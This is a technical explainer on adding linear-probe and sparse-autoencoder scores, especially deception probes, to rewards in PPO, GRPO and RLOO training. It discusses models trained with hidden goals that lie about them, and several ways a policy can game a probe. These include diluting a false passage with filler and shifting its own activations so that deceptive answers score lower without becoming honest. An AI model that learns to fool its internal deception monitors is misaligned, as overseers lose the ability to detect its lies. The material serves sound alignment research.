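# Linear-Probe and Sparse-Autoencoder Scores as Reward Terms in Online Reinforcement Learning

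## Background: probes, sparse autoencoders and online reinforcement learning

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict text and then often train it further by reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights to make responses with high rewards more likely. The reward usually comes from outside the model, such as from a unit test, a comparison with a known answer, or a second model that imitates human preferences. Developers can also add an internal score to the reward for the task. This score is the output of a small classifier that uses the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text to predict, for instance,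 whether a statement in the text is false.

### Activations and the linear probe

Current language models pass text through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. The value of this vector for one token at one layer is an activation, written h below, and typically has hundreds or thousands of entries. Each token's activation also depends on the tokens before it, so the activation at the last token of a response can reflect the whole response.

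A probe is a small classifier that predicts a labelled property from activations. In its linear form it computes

s = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The vector w has one weight for each entry of h, so it defines a direction in activation space. The product w·h measures how far an activation lies along that direction, b shifts the threshold, and the sigmoid function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. This is ordinary logistic regression. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes logistic regression at a single layer and token as the best-studied kind of activation probe.

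To train a probe, researchers collect responses and label each one y = 1 if it has the property and y = 0 if it does not. They run the language model over the responses, store the activations, and choose w and b to minimise the logistic loss, the average of −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]. A wrong score near 0 or 1 adds far more to the loss than a wrong score near 0.5. The language model's weights stay fixed. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) uses this method on Google's open Gemma 3 models. It takes the activation at the last token of each honest or deceptive response, fits a separate probe at every layer, and penalises large probe weights to limit overfitting.

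A probe's accuracy depends heavily on the layer it is trained on. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found that deception probes were close to chance (50% accuracy) in early layers, did best in the middle layers and declined slightly towards the end. They also found many separate directions from which a probe could predict deception, about 20 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter one. A single linear probe therefore captures one of many directions, and which one depends on the training data.

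Probes are commonly judged on ranking and calibration. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. If a probe is well calibrated, about 70% of the responses that score near 0.7 have the property. A probe can do well on one measure and badly on the other. One that gives every positive example 0.52 and every negative example 0.51 has a perfect AUROC but is badly calibrated, while one that gives every response the average rate of the property is calibrated but can't rank them. Both matter for a reward, because the ranking determines which responses training favours and the spacing between scores affects how strongly it favours them. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, selected their reward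 probes mainly by AUROC and then checked calibration separately.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labels, and so someone must decide in advance which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few units from a large dictionary, often many times larger than the activation itself, and then rebuilds the activation from them. In the basic version the encoder and decoder are

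f = ReLU(E h + e) and ĥ = D f + d,

where E and D are matrices, e and d are vectors of offsets, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one SAE feature, and the matching column of D is the direction that this feature contributes to the rebuilt activation ĥ. The training loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which drives most of them to zero on each token. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms. Designers usually fix the length of D's columns, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging D. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each token.

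This loss does not refer to honesty, correctness or any other human concept, so researchers label the features afterwards. They gather the passages on which a feature is most active, and a person or a language model writes a short description of what the passages have in common. Careful researchers then test whether the description predicts where the feature will be active in new text. The label is still a hypothesis, and a feature labelled "uncertainty" may also respond to unrelated text.

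A probe is fitted to labels, so it picks up their errors and anything else that correlates with them. An SAE is instead trained to reconstruct activations, so it may split the property of interest over several features or leave part of it in the reconstruction error. The word "feature" is ambiguous in this literature. Prasad and colleagues use it for any concept that a model represents internally, and the rewards in their experiment come from probes, not from an SAE.

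### Online reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and a response sampled from it is a rollout. Training is online when the rollouts come from the current policy rather than a fixed collection. In each iteration, the policy writes several rollouts for each prompt, a scoring procedure assigns rewards, the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages, and an update changes the weights. In *Learning on the Job* (Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues, 2025), for example, the model makes 16 attempts at each mathematics or coding task in the training set, and a verifier marks each attempt right or wrong before the update.

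The advantage A measures how much better a rollout, or a single token in it, did than a baseline. The update moves the weights in the direction A ∇ log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y for prompt x. This makes the response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. A good baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. The three algorithms that matter here differ mainly in how they compute the baseline.

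**PPO.** Proximal policy optimisation, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, learns its baseline. A second network, the value function, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come, and tokens after which the outlook improves receive positive advantages. PPO also limits the size of each update. With ρ as the ratio of a token's probability under the updated policy to its probability when the policy sampled it, PPO maximises

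min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token that had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability passes 0.12. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Language models may need it less. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time when they trained pretrained language models on human preferences, and that removing it made no meaningful difference.

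**GRPO.** The value function is usually about as large as the policy, which makes PPO expensive. Group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, dispenses with it and compares the rollouts for one prompt with each other. The advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If one of four rollouts earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the successful one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. When the only reward comes at the end, every token in a rollout shares the same advantage. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, point out that GRPO therefore reinforces the decisive step of a solution and the filler around it equally. They also show that a prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient when all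 its rollouts earn the same reward, as happens when a problem is far too easy or far too hard.

**REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO)** also samples several rollouts for each prompt, but it compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others. In the example above, the successful rollout gets 1 − 0 = 1 and each of the others gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. Leaving a rollout's own reward out of its baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The implementation described in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) treats rewards and baselines as constants when computing the gradient. Ahmadian and colleagues reported that RLOO did better than PPO on every model and preference dataset they tried.

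### The reference model and the KL penalty

Most of these set-ups keep another network in memory: the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy, usually from just before reinforcement learning. Its standard use is to measure how far the policy has moved. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities to every possible next token and grows as they differ. The KL penalty charges the policy for this distance. In the form that Ahmadian and colleagues use, the reward for a response becomes

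R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the price. PPO traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward token by token, while the original GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term and leaves the advantages alone. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04 with 64 rollouts for each question.

PPO's clipping restrains each round of updates relative to the policy that produced the current rollouts, but the policy can still move arbitrarily far over many rounds. The KL penalty instead penalizes divergence from a fixed starting policy. It compares only output probabilities, so it does not directly limit how much the policy's internal activations change.

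Developers now disagree about whether the KL penalty is necessary. *DeepSeekMath* gives the traditional reason for using it in PPO, which is to limit overoptimisation, where training raises the score of an imperfect reward model while real quality stalls or falls. Ahmadian and colleagues also call the penalty crucial, because without it the text loses coherence. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many developers who train models for reasoning on checkable answers now switch it off, and Hübotter and colleagues left it out because their model had to do well only on its target tasks. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), by contrast, GRPO without a KL term collapsed when rewards were sparse. But that experiment is weak evidence about pretrained language models, because it trained models from scratch and measured the distance from the policy that had produced the rollouts,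 not from a reference model. An internal score is much more like a learned reward model than a unit test, so the traditional concern about overoptimisation applies to it in full.

### Why use an internal score as a reward

Reinforcement learning works best where outputs are easy to check, as when a program passes or fails its tests. Many other qualities have no such verifier, such as whether a long biographical answer is accurate, whether advice is helpful, or whether an agent has reported its work honestly. The usual substitute is a second language model as judge, sometimes with web search, which quickly becomes expensive when one response contains a dozen claims. A probe needs only a small calculation on the activations from a single pass of the text through the model. In the experiment on false claims by Prasad and colleagues, the probe-based reward was about 90 times cheaper per rewarded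 correction than the judge with search that had labeled the probes' training data.

Prasad and colleagues also argue that a very simple probe on existing representations has fewer ways to go wrong than a large reward model, which can fit limited data in many ways, some of them badly wrong on new responses. This is plausible for the fitting stage, but it does not by itself establish that the probe will stay accurate once a policy trains against it.

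Activations may also contain information that the text leaves out. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with two models deliberately trained to have different hidden goals. Both models denied having a particular goal, but only one was telling the truth. No reader could have told the two transcripts apart, because they had the same structure and the models' reasoning was removed. A probe trained on other kinds of falsehood separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a threshold fixed beforehand, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The probe was a small transformer that combined activations from many tokens and six layers, rather than a linear probe. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports a simpler comparison, in which the best linear probe on the smallest Gemma 3 model reached an AUROC of 0.999 on one dataset, 0.442 above a classifier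 that saw only word frequencies. Word frequencies are a weak baseline, and a capable judge that read the same responses might have closed much of that gap.

### Prediction is not causation

A high AUROC shows that a property can be predicted from the activations, but not that the model uses the property. For example, activations may encode which exam a mathematics question comes from because the wording reveals it, even if the model's answer depends only on the mathematics. A probe for the exam would then score well, but erasing that information would not change any of the answers.

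A high AUROC also does not guarantee that the probe detects the intended property. If the deceptive responses in a training set are longer, or come from a different kind of prompt, the probe can reduce its logistic loss as well by tracking length or prompt as by tracking deception. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports such a case. Its linear probe was meant to capture whether a model recognises a response as deceptive, but in one of the two models, changing the generating prompt while keeping the label constant moved the score as much as changing the label did.

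To show that a model uses what a probe finds, researchers have to change the activations and observe whether the behaviour changes. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) first trained a two-layer probe to predict, before a model began writing its answer, whether the answer would be correct. Then, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they zeroed the 1% of activation entries on which the probe relied most, one layer at a time. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over four layers, compared with 74.6% when they zeroed random entries. Zeroing the probe's entries barely reduced factual recall in the one layer where they tested it.

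So the model needs those entries for mathematics, but it is less certain that it needs them because they encode the chance of success. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that the selected entries may overlap with unusually large ones, whose removal could harm the model regardless of what they encode.

A score can work as a reward term even if the direction it measures has no effect on the model's behaviour, because it may still rank responses correctly. But if such a score is computed from the policy's own activations, a training update can raise it without changing the policy's behaviour.

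## Building the score and adding it to the task reward

A probe assigns a number to one activation, but a response has an activation for every token at every layer. To build a reward, developers choose which activations to read, pool the probe's outputs into one internal score, rescale that score and combine it with the task reward. Each choice affects which responses training favours. In GRPO, the final normalisation can also override the weight developers gave the score.

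### Choosing the layer and pooling the tokens

Developers usually choose the layer by fitting a probe at each one and comparing the probes on held-out examples. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each probe predicted whether GPT-4o would judge that an answer to a science question satisfied a criterion in the rubric, the list of criteria written for that question. They measured agreement with GPT-4o by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two labels and averages the results. It rose from 0.738 at layer 1 to 0.833 at layer 16, then stayed between 0.828 and 0.841 up to the last layer, so the exact choice among the later layers made little difference. But such a comparison uses fixed text, so it can't show which layer's score would stay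 most accurate once a policy trains against it.

If s₁, …, s_T are the probe's scores at the T tokens of a response, the common pooling rules are

- last: s_T
- mean: (s₁ + … + s_T) / T
- sum: s₁ + … + s_T
- maximum: the largest of s₁, …, s_T.

Summing the token scores rewards length. If every token scores 0.6, a 100-token response gets 60 and a 200-token response gets 120, even if the extra text adds nothing. If the score marks an unwanted property and developers subtract it, the sum instead favours shorter responses.

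The mean removes this direct dependence on length but lets a policy dilute a bad passage. Suppose a deception probe gives 0.9 to each of the 20 tokens in a false sentence and 0.1 to the other 80 tokens. The mean is 0.26. Adding 300 harmless tokens at 0.1 lowers it to 0.14, although the false sentence is still there. The maximum is 0.9 in both cases. But it depends on a single token, and a longer response gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm.

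A last-token score can reflect the whole response, but it also depends on how the text ends. Xie and colleagues controlled the ending by putting the question, the response and one criterion into a prompt that ended by asking whether the response met the criterion. Their probe read the activation at the prompt's last token and reached a macro-F1 of 0.834, compared with 0.761 for a probe that used the mean activation. The gap is probably partly because the criterion came after the response, so the activations on the response's tokens could not contain information about it. Mean pooling might do better with a probe that reads responses without an added question.

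Developers can also use attention-based probes, as Prasad and colleagues did. These probes learn how much weight to give each token when pooling. They can give more weight to the names and dates in a claim, but they have more parameters to fit than a single linear direction.

### Logit, probability or threshold

Developers can use the probe's probability as the score, or the logit z = w·h + b before the sigmoid, which has no upper or lower limit. They can also set a threshold and assign a score of 1 above it and 0 below. Xie and colleagues used the probabilities as rewards and applied thresholds only to measure accuracy.

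Probabilities have a fixed range, which makes them easy to weigh against a task reward, but they saturate. A rise in the logit from 0 to 1 moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while a rise from 6 to 7 moves it only from 0.9975 to 0.9991. If most rollouts have large logits, their probabilities are almost identical.

Xie and colleagues found this saturation with a probe on the larger Qwen3-8B. On fixed responses, it was more accurate than the probe on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with a macro-F1 of 0.864 against 0.835. But in eight groups of four rollouts from late in training, the 8B probe scored every rollout above 0.95, and the standard deviation within a group averaged 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7B probe. The policy trained on the 8B probe's rewards also ended up worse. Eight groups per probe is a small sample, and the experiment did not vary saturation on its own, so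 other differences between the probes may have contributed. In both runs, the activations came from a frozen judge model, and the policy was a separate model, Qwen3-4B-Base.

Logits keep distinctions that probabilities lose. The drawback is that a few extreme logits can dominate the reward, and a probe's logits mean little far outside the range of its training data. A compromise is to shift and stretch the logit before applying the sigmoid:

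s = σ(k(z − c)).

With k = 1 and c = 6.5, logits of 6 and 7 become 0.38 and 0.62. The result separates the rollouts but is no longer a calibrated probability. As k grows, the formula approaches a threshold at c. Jiao, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Operator*, used the same kind of steepness parameter to train vision-language models to estimate distances and sizes. Their reward for an error e was 2/(1 + exp(ke)), and they raised k from 1 to 100 during training. An error of 0.1 earned 0.95 at the start and almost nothing at the end, when the reward was close to pass or fail. They did not test the method on probes.

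The simplest approach is to fix c and k before training. If developers recompute them from each batch, the same response can receive different rewards at different times, and the average score no longer reflects a rise in average quality.

Developers who use several scores also need a rule for combining them. Xie and colleagues averaged the criterion probabilities, weighting each by the criterion's importance. Some criteria described mistakes and had negative weights, so the researchers reworded them as mistakes to avoid and used the absolute values of their weights. A higher score then always meant a better response.

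### Adding and multiplying

The most direct way to include an internal score s is to add it to the task reward r:

R = r + λs,

where λ sets the weight of the score. Developers who want less of the property subtract the term instead.

If the task reward is supposed to come first, λ must be small enough that no wrong rollout can outrank a correct one. Let correct rollouts earn r_c and wrong ones r_w, and let scores lie between s_min and s_max. The highest total for a wrong rollout is r_w + λs_max, and the lowest for a correct one is r_c + λs_min. The first is smaller than the second exactly when

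λ(s_max − s_min) < r_c − r_w.

So λ times the range of the score must be smaller than the gap in task reward. With task rewards of 0 and 1 and a probability as the score, λ must be below 1. With logits clipped to between −5 and 5, it must be below 0.1. With unclipped logits, or with a sum over an unlimited number of tokens, no positive λ gives the guarantee. For graded task rewards, the relevant gap is the smallest difference between two possible rewards. If a program earns 0.1 for each of ten tests it passes and the score is a probability, λ must be below 0.1 so that a higher score can't make up for a failed test.

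When the condition fails, the sum can also hide which reward a rollout earned. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO gives two rollouts the same advantage whenever their summed rewards are equal, even if the individual rewards differ. With λ = 1 and a thresholded score, a correct answer that fails the probe and a wrong answer that passes it both total 1. With λ = 0.5, they total 1 and 0.5.

The condition only constrains comparisons between individual rollouts. Training maximises the average reward, so a policy can still give up some accuracy for a higher score. Suppose λ = 0.2 and an update lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points but raises the average score by 0.3. The average total reward changes by −0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = +0.01, an increase, even though every correct rollout still outranks every wrong one.

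The alternative is to multiply:

R = r · s.

When the score is multiplied by a task reward r of 0 or 1, a wrong rollout gets 0 whatever its score, so the policy can't gain reward by raising the scores of wrong answers. The score only ranks the correct rollouts. Prasad and colleagues similarly multiplied their probe's score by two ratings from the original model, one for legibility and one for whether the text was on topic, and their policy's corrections improved over training.

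Multiplying the task reward by the score gives no signal when every rollout is wrong, and a correct rollout with a score near 0 earns hardly more than a wrong one. With graded task rewards, a rollout with a lower task reward can earn more in total than one with a higher task reward, since 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 is more than 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.50. When the task reward is negative, a lower score earns more. At r = −3, a score of 0.9 gives −2.7 and a score of 0.1 gives −0.3.

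A third option is to add the score only when the task reward reaches a threshold. Then a correct rollout earns 1 + λs and a wrong one earns 0, so even a correct rollout with a score of 0 earns 1 more than a wrong one. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this rule with a reward for short answers, which is also easier to earn than correctness. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics and counted the responses that exceeded the length limit. Under plain addition with GRPO, lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed this share by less than half a percentage point on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, lowering the weight had a steadier effect. GRPO's accuracy on the AIME problems was 53.3%, compared with 50.2%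 under plain addition, but the share of responses over the limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%.

These results concern length, but they suggest that developers shouldn't choose λ by its size alone. The inequality gives an upper limit. To see how much influence the score will have, developers also need to compare how much λs and r vary among rollouts for the same prompt, because GRPO uses only those differences.

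### How GRPO can cancel the weight

Take a group of four rollouts that all solve the task, with internal scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and λ = 0.1. The totals are 1.02, 1.04, 1.06 and 1.08. Their mean is 1.05 and their standard deviation is about 0.0224, so the normalised advantages are

−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

With λ = 0.01, the differences between the totals shrink tenfold, and so does the standard deviation. The advantages are the same. In general, when r is constant within a group,

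A = λ(s − mean of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s),

and λ cancels. The one exception comes from the small constant that most implementations add to the denominator to avoid division by zero, which matters only when the spread of λs is about as small as the constant.

In a group with task rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and scores of 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, λ affects the advantages. The task reward alone would give advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. With λ = 0.1, they are about 0.94, 1.06, −0.94 and −1.06, so the score makes only a small adjustment, as the developers intended. With λ = 1, they become 0.34, 1.37, −0.34 and −1.37.

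So a small λ limits the score's influence only in groups where rollouts differ in task reward. A group with equal task rewards, whether its answers are all right or all wrong, would normally contribute nothing to the policy gradient. Once developers add an internal score, the same group produces an update of normal size that depends entirely on the score. Such groups are common. If attempts are independent and the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, all four rollouts succeed in about 66% of groups. As the policy masters its training problems, more of its updates come from the internal score.

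Some training methods discard groups with no variation in reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes dynamic sampling in DAPO, a variant of GRPO, as doing this. Adding an internal score to the total reward leaves almost no group with exactly equal rewards, so developers who want to keep this filter have to apply it to the task reward alone.

If Xie and colleagues' implementation divided rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, the saturated 8B probe would still have produced full-strength updates. GRPO would have scaled the probe's spread of 0.0005 up to the same size as a spread of 0.3, so the policy would have been updated on differences far smaller than the probe could measure reliably. Xie and colleagues instead suggest that the nearly constant rewards left GRPO with little variation to learn from.

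The shared standard deviation has two other effects. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a group split 7 to 1 has a smaller standard deviation than one split 4 to 4, so its advantages are larger. With binary rewards the standard deviations are about 0.33 and 0.50, so the same difference in score counts about 1.5 times as much in the 7-to-1 group. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that rewards that move in opposite directions can shrink the denominator and amplify noise. With λ = 0.9, suppose the two correct rollouts score 0 and the two wrong ones score 1. The totals are 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9, and GRPO turns this gap of 0.1 into advantages of 1 and −1.

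### Changing the normalisation

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. In the group of four correct rollouts with λ = 0.1, the advantages become −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03. With λ = 0.01 they are ten times smaller. In the mixed group they are 0.47, 0.53, −0.47 and −0.53. λ again controls how much the score affects the advantages, and the score has little influence when all the rollouts in a group get the same task reward.

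RLOO behaves the same way. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that RLOO's advantages equal Dr. GRPO's multiplied by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of rollouts in the group. For a group of four, the factor is 4/3.

Dr. GRPO also changes how length affects the loss. The original GRPO divides each rollout's loss by its number of tokens, so the penalty per token is smaller for a long bad response than for a short one. This encourages longer bad responses even if developers use mean pooling to keep length out of the internal score. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found a similar length bias in several open-source implementations of PPO.

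Removing the standard deviation has had mixed results. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two short runs on grade-school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.526 for standard GRPO. The gains of 0.003 and 0.018 were about the size of the difference between the two runs. Liu and colleagues tested the change with two rewards, one from −3 to 3 for correct use of software tools and one of either 0 or 1 for correct format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, standard GRPO produced the right format 76.33% of the time on average, while GRPO without the standard deviation never produced it.

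The same mechanism that cancels λ may explain the failure. The division gives the format reward a full-strength update in any group whose rollouts tie on correctness. When the division is removed, the format reward stays at its original scale, where its range is 1 and the correctness reward's is 6. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability and did not test this mechanism. Whatever the cause, developers who drop the division to limit an internal score's influence may find that the score no longer has any effect, and may need a larger λ.

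Liu and colleagues' own method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

A = A_task + λA_score.

If every rollout receives the same task reward, A_task is 0 and the score contributes in proportion to λ. The table compares the three methods on the two example groups.

| Method | All correct, λ = 0.1 | All correct, λ = 0.01 | Two correct, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 0.94, 1.06, −0.94, −1.06 |
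| Without standard deviation | −0.03, −0.01, 0.01, 0.03 | −0.003, −0.001, 0.001, 0.003 | 0.47, 0.53, −0.47, −0.53 |
| Separate normalisation | −0.13, −0.04, 0.04, 0.13 | −0.013, −0.004, 0.004, 0.013 | 0.90, 1.10, −0.90, −1.10 |

The last row leaves out GDPO's final step, which rescales the advantages over the whole batch. If nearly every group in the batch has equal task rewards, that step cancels λ again.

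Separate normalisation did better than GRPO in most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons. *Two is better than one* (2026) also reports a benefit when training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with two rewards. Accuracy stayed near its peak when each reward was normalised separately, but peaked early and then declined when the sum was normalised. The paper attributes this difference to the reward with more variation dominating the sum.

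Normalising the score separately from the task reward does not solve saturation, because it still scales a spread of 0.0005 up to unit standard deviation, and only the weight λ limits the effect on the total reward. It also changes how small λ must be to keep correct rollouts ahead of wrong ones. With binary task rewards, the normalised gap between right and wrong is at least 2, and the normalised scores of G rollouts can span at most √(2G). A wrong rollout therefore can't outrank a correct one if λ < √(2/G), which is about 0.71 for four rollouts and 0.35 for sixteen.

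### Per-token scores in PPO

PPO can give a reward at every token, so developers can either pay the whole internal score at the end of the response or pay a part of it at each step. Let x_t be the prompt and the text written so far, and let r_t be the total reward for the next token, including its share of the internal score. With V(x_t) as the value function's estimate at that point, PPO builds its advantages from the temporal-difference error

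δ_t = r_t + γV(x_{t+1}) − V(x_t),

where γ discounts later rewards and is often 1 for language models. Suppose V is 0.60 before a token, the token earns 0.05 from the probe, and V is 0.40 afterwards. The error is 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.15. The token had a positive score, but it led to a worse position, so PPO makes it less likely.

A per-token score gives earlier feedback than a single reward at the end, but the scores add up, so longer responses can again get more reward because of their length. If the probe's score averages 0.02 per token, it adds 6 to the reward for a 300-token response and 2 for a 100-token response. Developers can subtract a typical score from each token's score, but the policy will still gain by writing more of whatever scores above that level.

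Standard GRPO can't use the timing of these rewards because it adds them up and gives every token in the rollout the same advantage. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) notes that some variants instead give each token the reward that comes after it. Mishra and colleagues argue that standard GRPO becomes biased when rewards arrive at several steps, because it credits later steps with rewards that the policy has already received. The bias is in the estimated advantage of each step. Before division by the standard deviation, these earlier rewards cancel on average in the policy gradient because the current token can't affect them, so they mainly add noise.

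In PPO, the value function must predict the internal score as well as the task reward. It learns from past rollouts, which works if the same text always gets the same score. If developers read the score from the current policy's activations, each update can change the score for identical text. Suppose the value function predicts an internal score of 0.30, but after an update the same responses score 0.50. If developers compute advantages from the full remaining reward, every token appears 0.20 better than expected, although the text has not improved.

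An outdated baseline adds noise to the policy gradient but does not bias it, because the baseline does not depend on which token the policy chose. The temporal-difference error also uses V(x_{t+1}) to estimate future reward, and errors in that estimate do bias the update. A snapshot refreshed at intervals keeps the score steady between refreshes but makes it jump at each one, and the value function then needs time to adjust.

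GRPO and RLOO avoid part of this problem because they compute the baseline from rollouts scored at the same moment. A change cancels if it raises every score in the group by the same amount, but not if it affects some responses more than others.

### Potential-based shaping

Sometimes developers want an internal score to speed up learning without changing what the policy learns to do. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to add such a reward safely. They defined a potential Φ(x), a number for each state, and paid the policy for changes in it:

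F_t = γΦ(x_{t+1}) − Φ(x_t).

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and Φ could be a probe's estimate that the answer will turn out correct. The policy gets a bonus for a token that raises the estimate and a penalty for one that lowers it.

The discounted sum of these rewards over T tokens telescopes, because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

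F₀ + γF₁ + … + γ^(T−1) F_{T−1} = γ^T Φ(x_T) − Φ(x₀).

If developers set the potential of every finished response to 0, only −Φ(x₀) is left. This term depends only on the prompt, so it changes the reward of every response to that prompt by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged.

For example, let γ = 1 and let the potential be 0.5 at the prompt. In one response, the potential moves to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9, then ends at 0. The shaping rewards are 0.2, −0.3, 0.5 and −0.9, which add up to −0.5. In another response, the potential moves to 0.6 and 0.2, then ends at 0. The shaping rewards are 0.1, −0.4 and −0.2, which also add up to −0.5.

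The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The potential must depend only on the state.
- The shaping term must use the same γ as the task.
- The final potential must be 0 for every response, including those that the length limit cuts off.

The last condition requires resetting the potential at the end of the response. If the first response kept its final potential of 0.9 and the second kept 0.2, their totals would be 0.4 and −0.3. These totals differ by 0.7, exactly the difference between the responses' last scores. Rewarding changes in a probe's score without resetting it at the end is therefore the same as adding the last-token score to the reward, and can change the best policy in the same way.

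If the potential changes during training, the intermediate terms in the sum still cancel as long as developers score every prefix of a rollout with the same weights, rather than scoring some before an update and others after it. Even then, PPO's value function has to adjust as the potential changes.

Shaping helps only where an algorithm uses the timing of rewards. In standard GRPO, the shaping rewards add up to the same total for every rollout in a group, so subtracting the group mean removes them. In PPO, the correct value function under shaping is the original one minus the potential Φ. Once PPO has learned it, each token's advantage is the same as without shaping. Shaping helps before then, while the value function is still inaccurate, because a good potential supplies some of what it has yet to learn.

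This makes potential-based shaping suitable for a probe that predicts success at the task. It is unsuitable when the internal score stands for a separate goal that the task reward does not measure, such as honesty, because developers then want the score to change which policy is best. They have to combine the score with the task reward, by addition or multiplication, so that the policy can earn more reward by raising the score.

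## What the policy gradient passes through the score

When the internal score comes from the policy's own activations, training can raise it either by making high-scoring responses more likely or by changing the activations that a given response produces. PPO and GRPO compute a gradient only for the first. Researchers disagree about how much this protects a probe.

### The two terms

Let θ stand for the policy's weights and s(y, θ) for the internal score of response y under those weights. For a single prompt, the expected score is

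J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) s(y, θ),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The weights appear in both factors, so the product rule gives

∇J = Σ s(y, θ) ∇π_θ(y) + Σ π_θ(y) ∇s(y, θ).

Since ∇π = π ∇log π, both sums are averages over responses from the policy:

∇J = E[s(y, θ) ∇log π_θ(y)] + E[∇s(y, θ)].

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives this formula for any quantity that depends on the same parameters as the distribution it is averaged over. The first average, here called the text term, captures how the weights affect which responses the policy generates, and the second, the direct term, captures how they affect the score of a fixed response. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Weber, Heess and colleagues, 2019) interprets the two terms the same way.

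Suppose a policy answers honestly 60% of the time and deceptively 40% of the time, and a deception probe scores honest answers 0.1 and deceptive answers 0.9. The expected score is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42. If training makes the policy honest 70% of the time, the expected score falls to 0.34. It also falls to 0.34 if the policy deceives as often as before but its activations change so that the probe scores deceptive answers 0.7. A log of the average score would not distinguish these two changes.

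For a linear probe, the direct term contains

∇s = s(1 − s) ∇(w·h).

The term that differentiates the score gives, for every weight that affects the activation h, the change that would move h along the probe's direction w while the text stays the same. Weights in layers after the probed one receive no gradient from this term. The text term uses much less information, because it needs only the value of the score for each sampled response, not its derivative. Schulman, Heess and colleagues note that estimates of this kind tend to be noisier.

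### What PPO and GRPO leave out

PPO and GRPO treat the score as a stored number. The software computes the advantages from it and then differentiates only the log-probabilities of the tokens. Programmers call this detaching the score, or applying a stop-gradient. Apart from clipping and normalisation, the update keeps the text term and drops the direct term.

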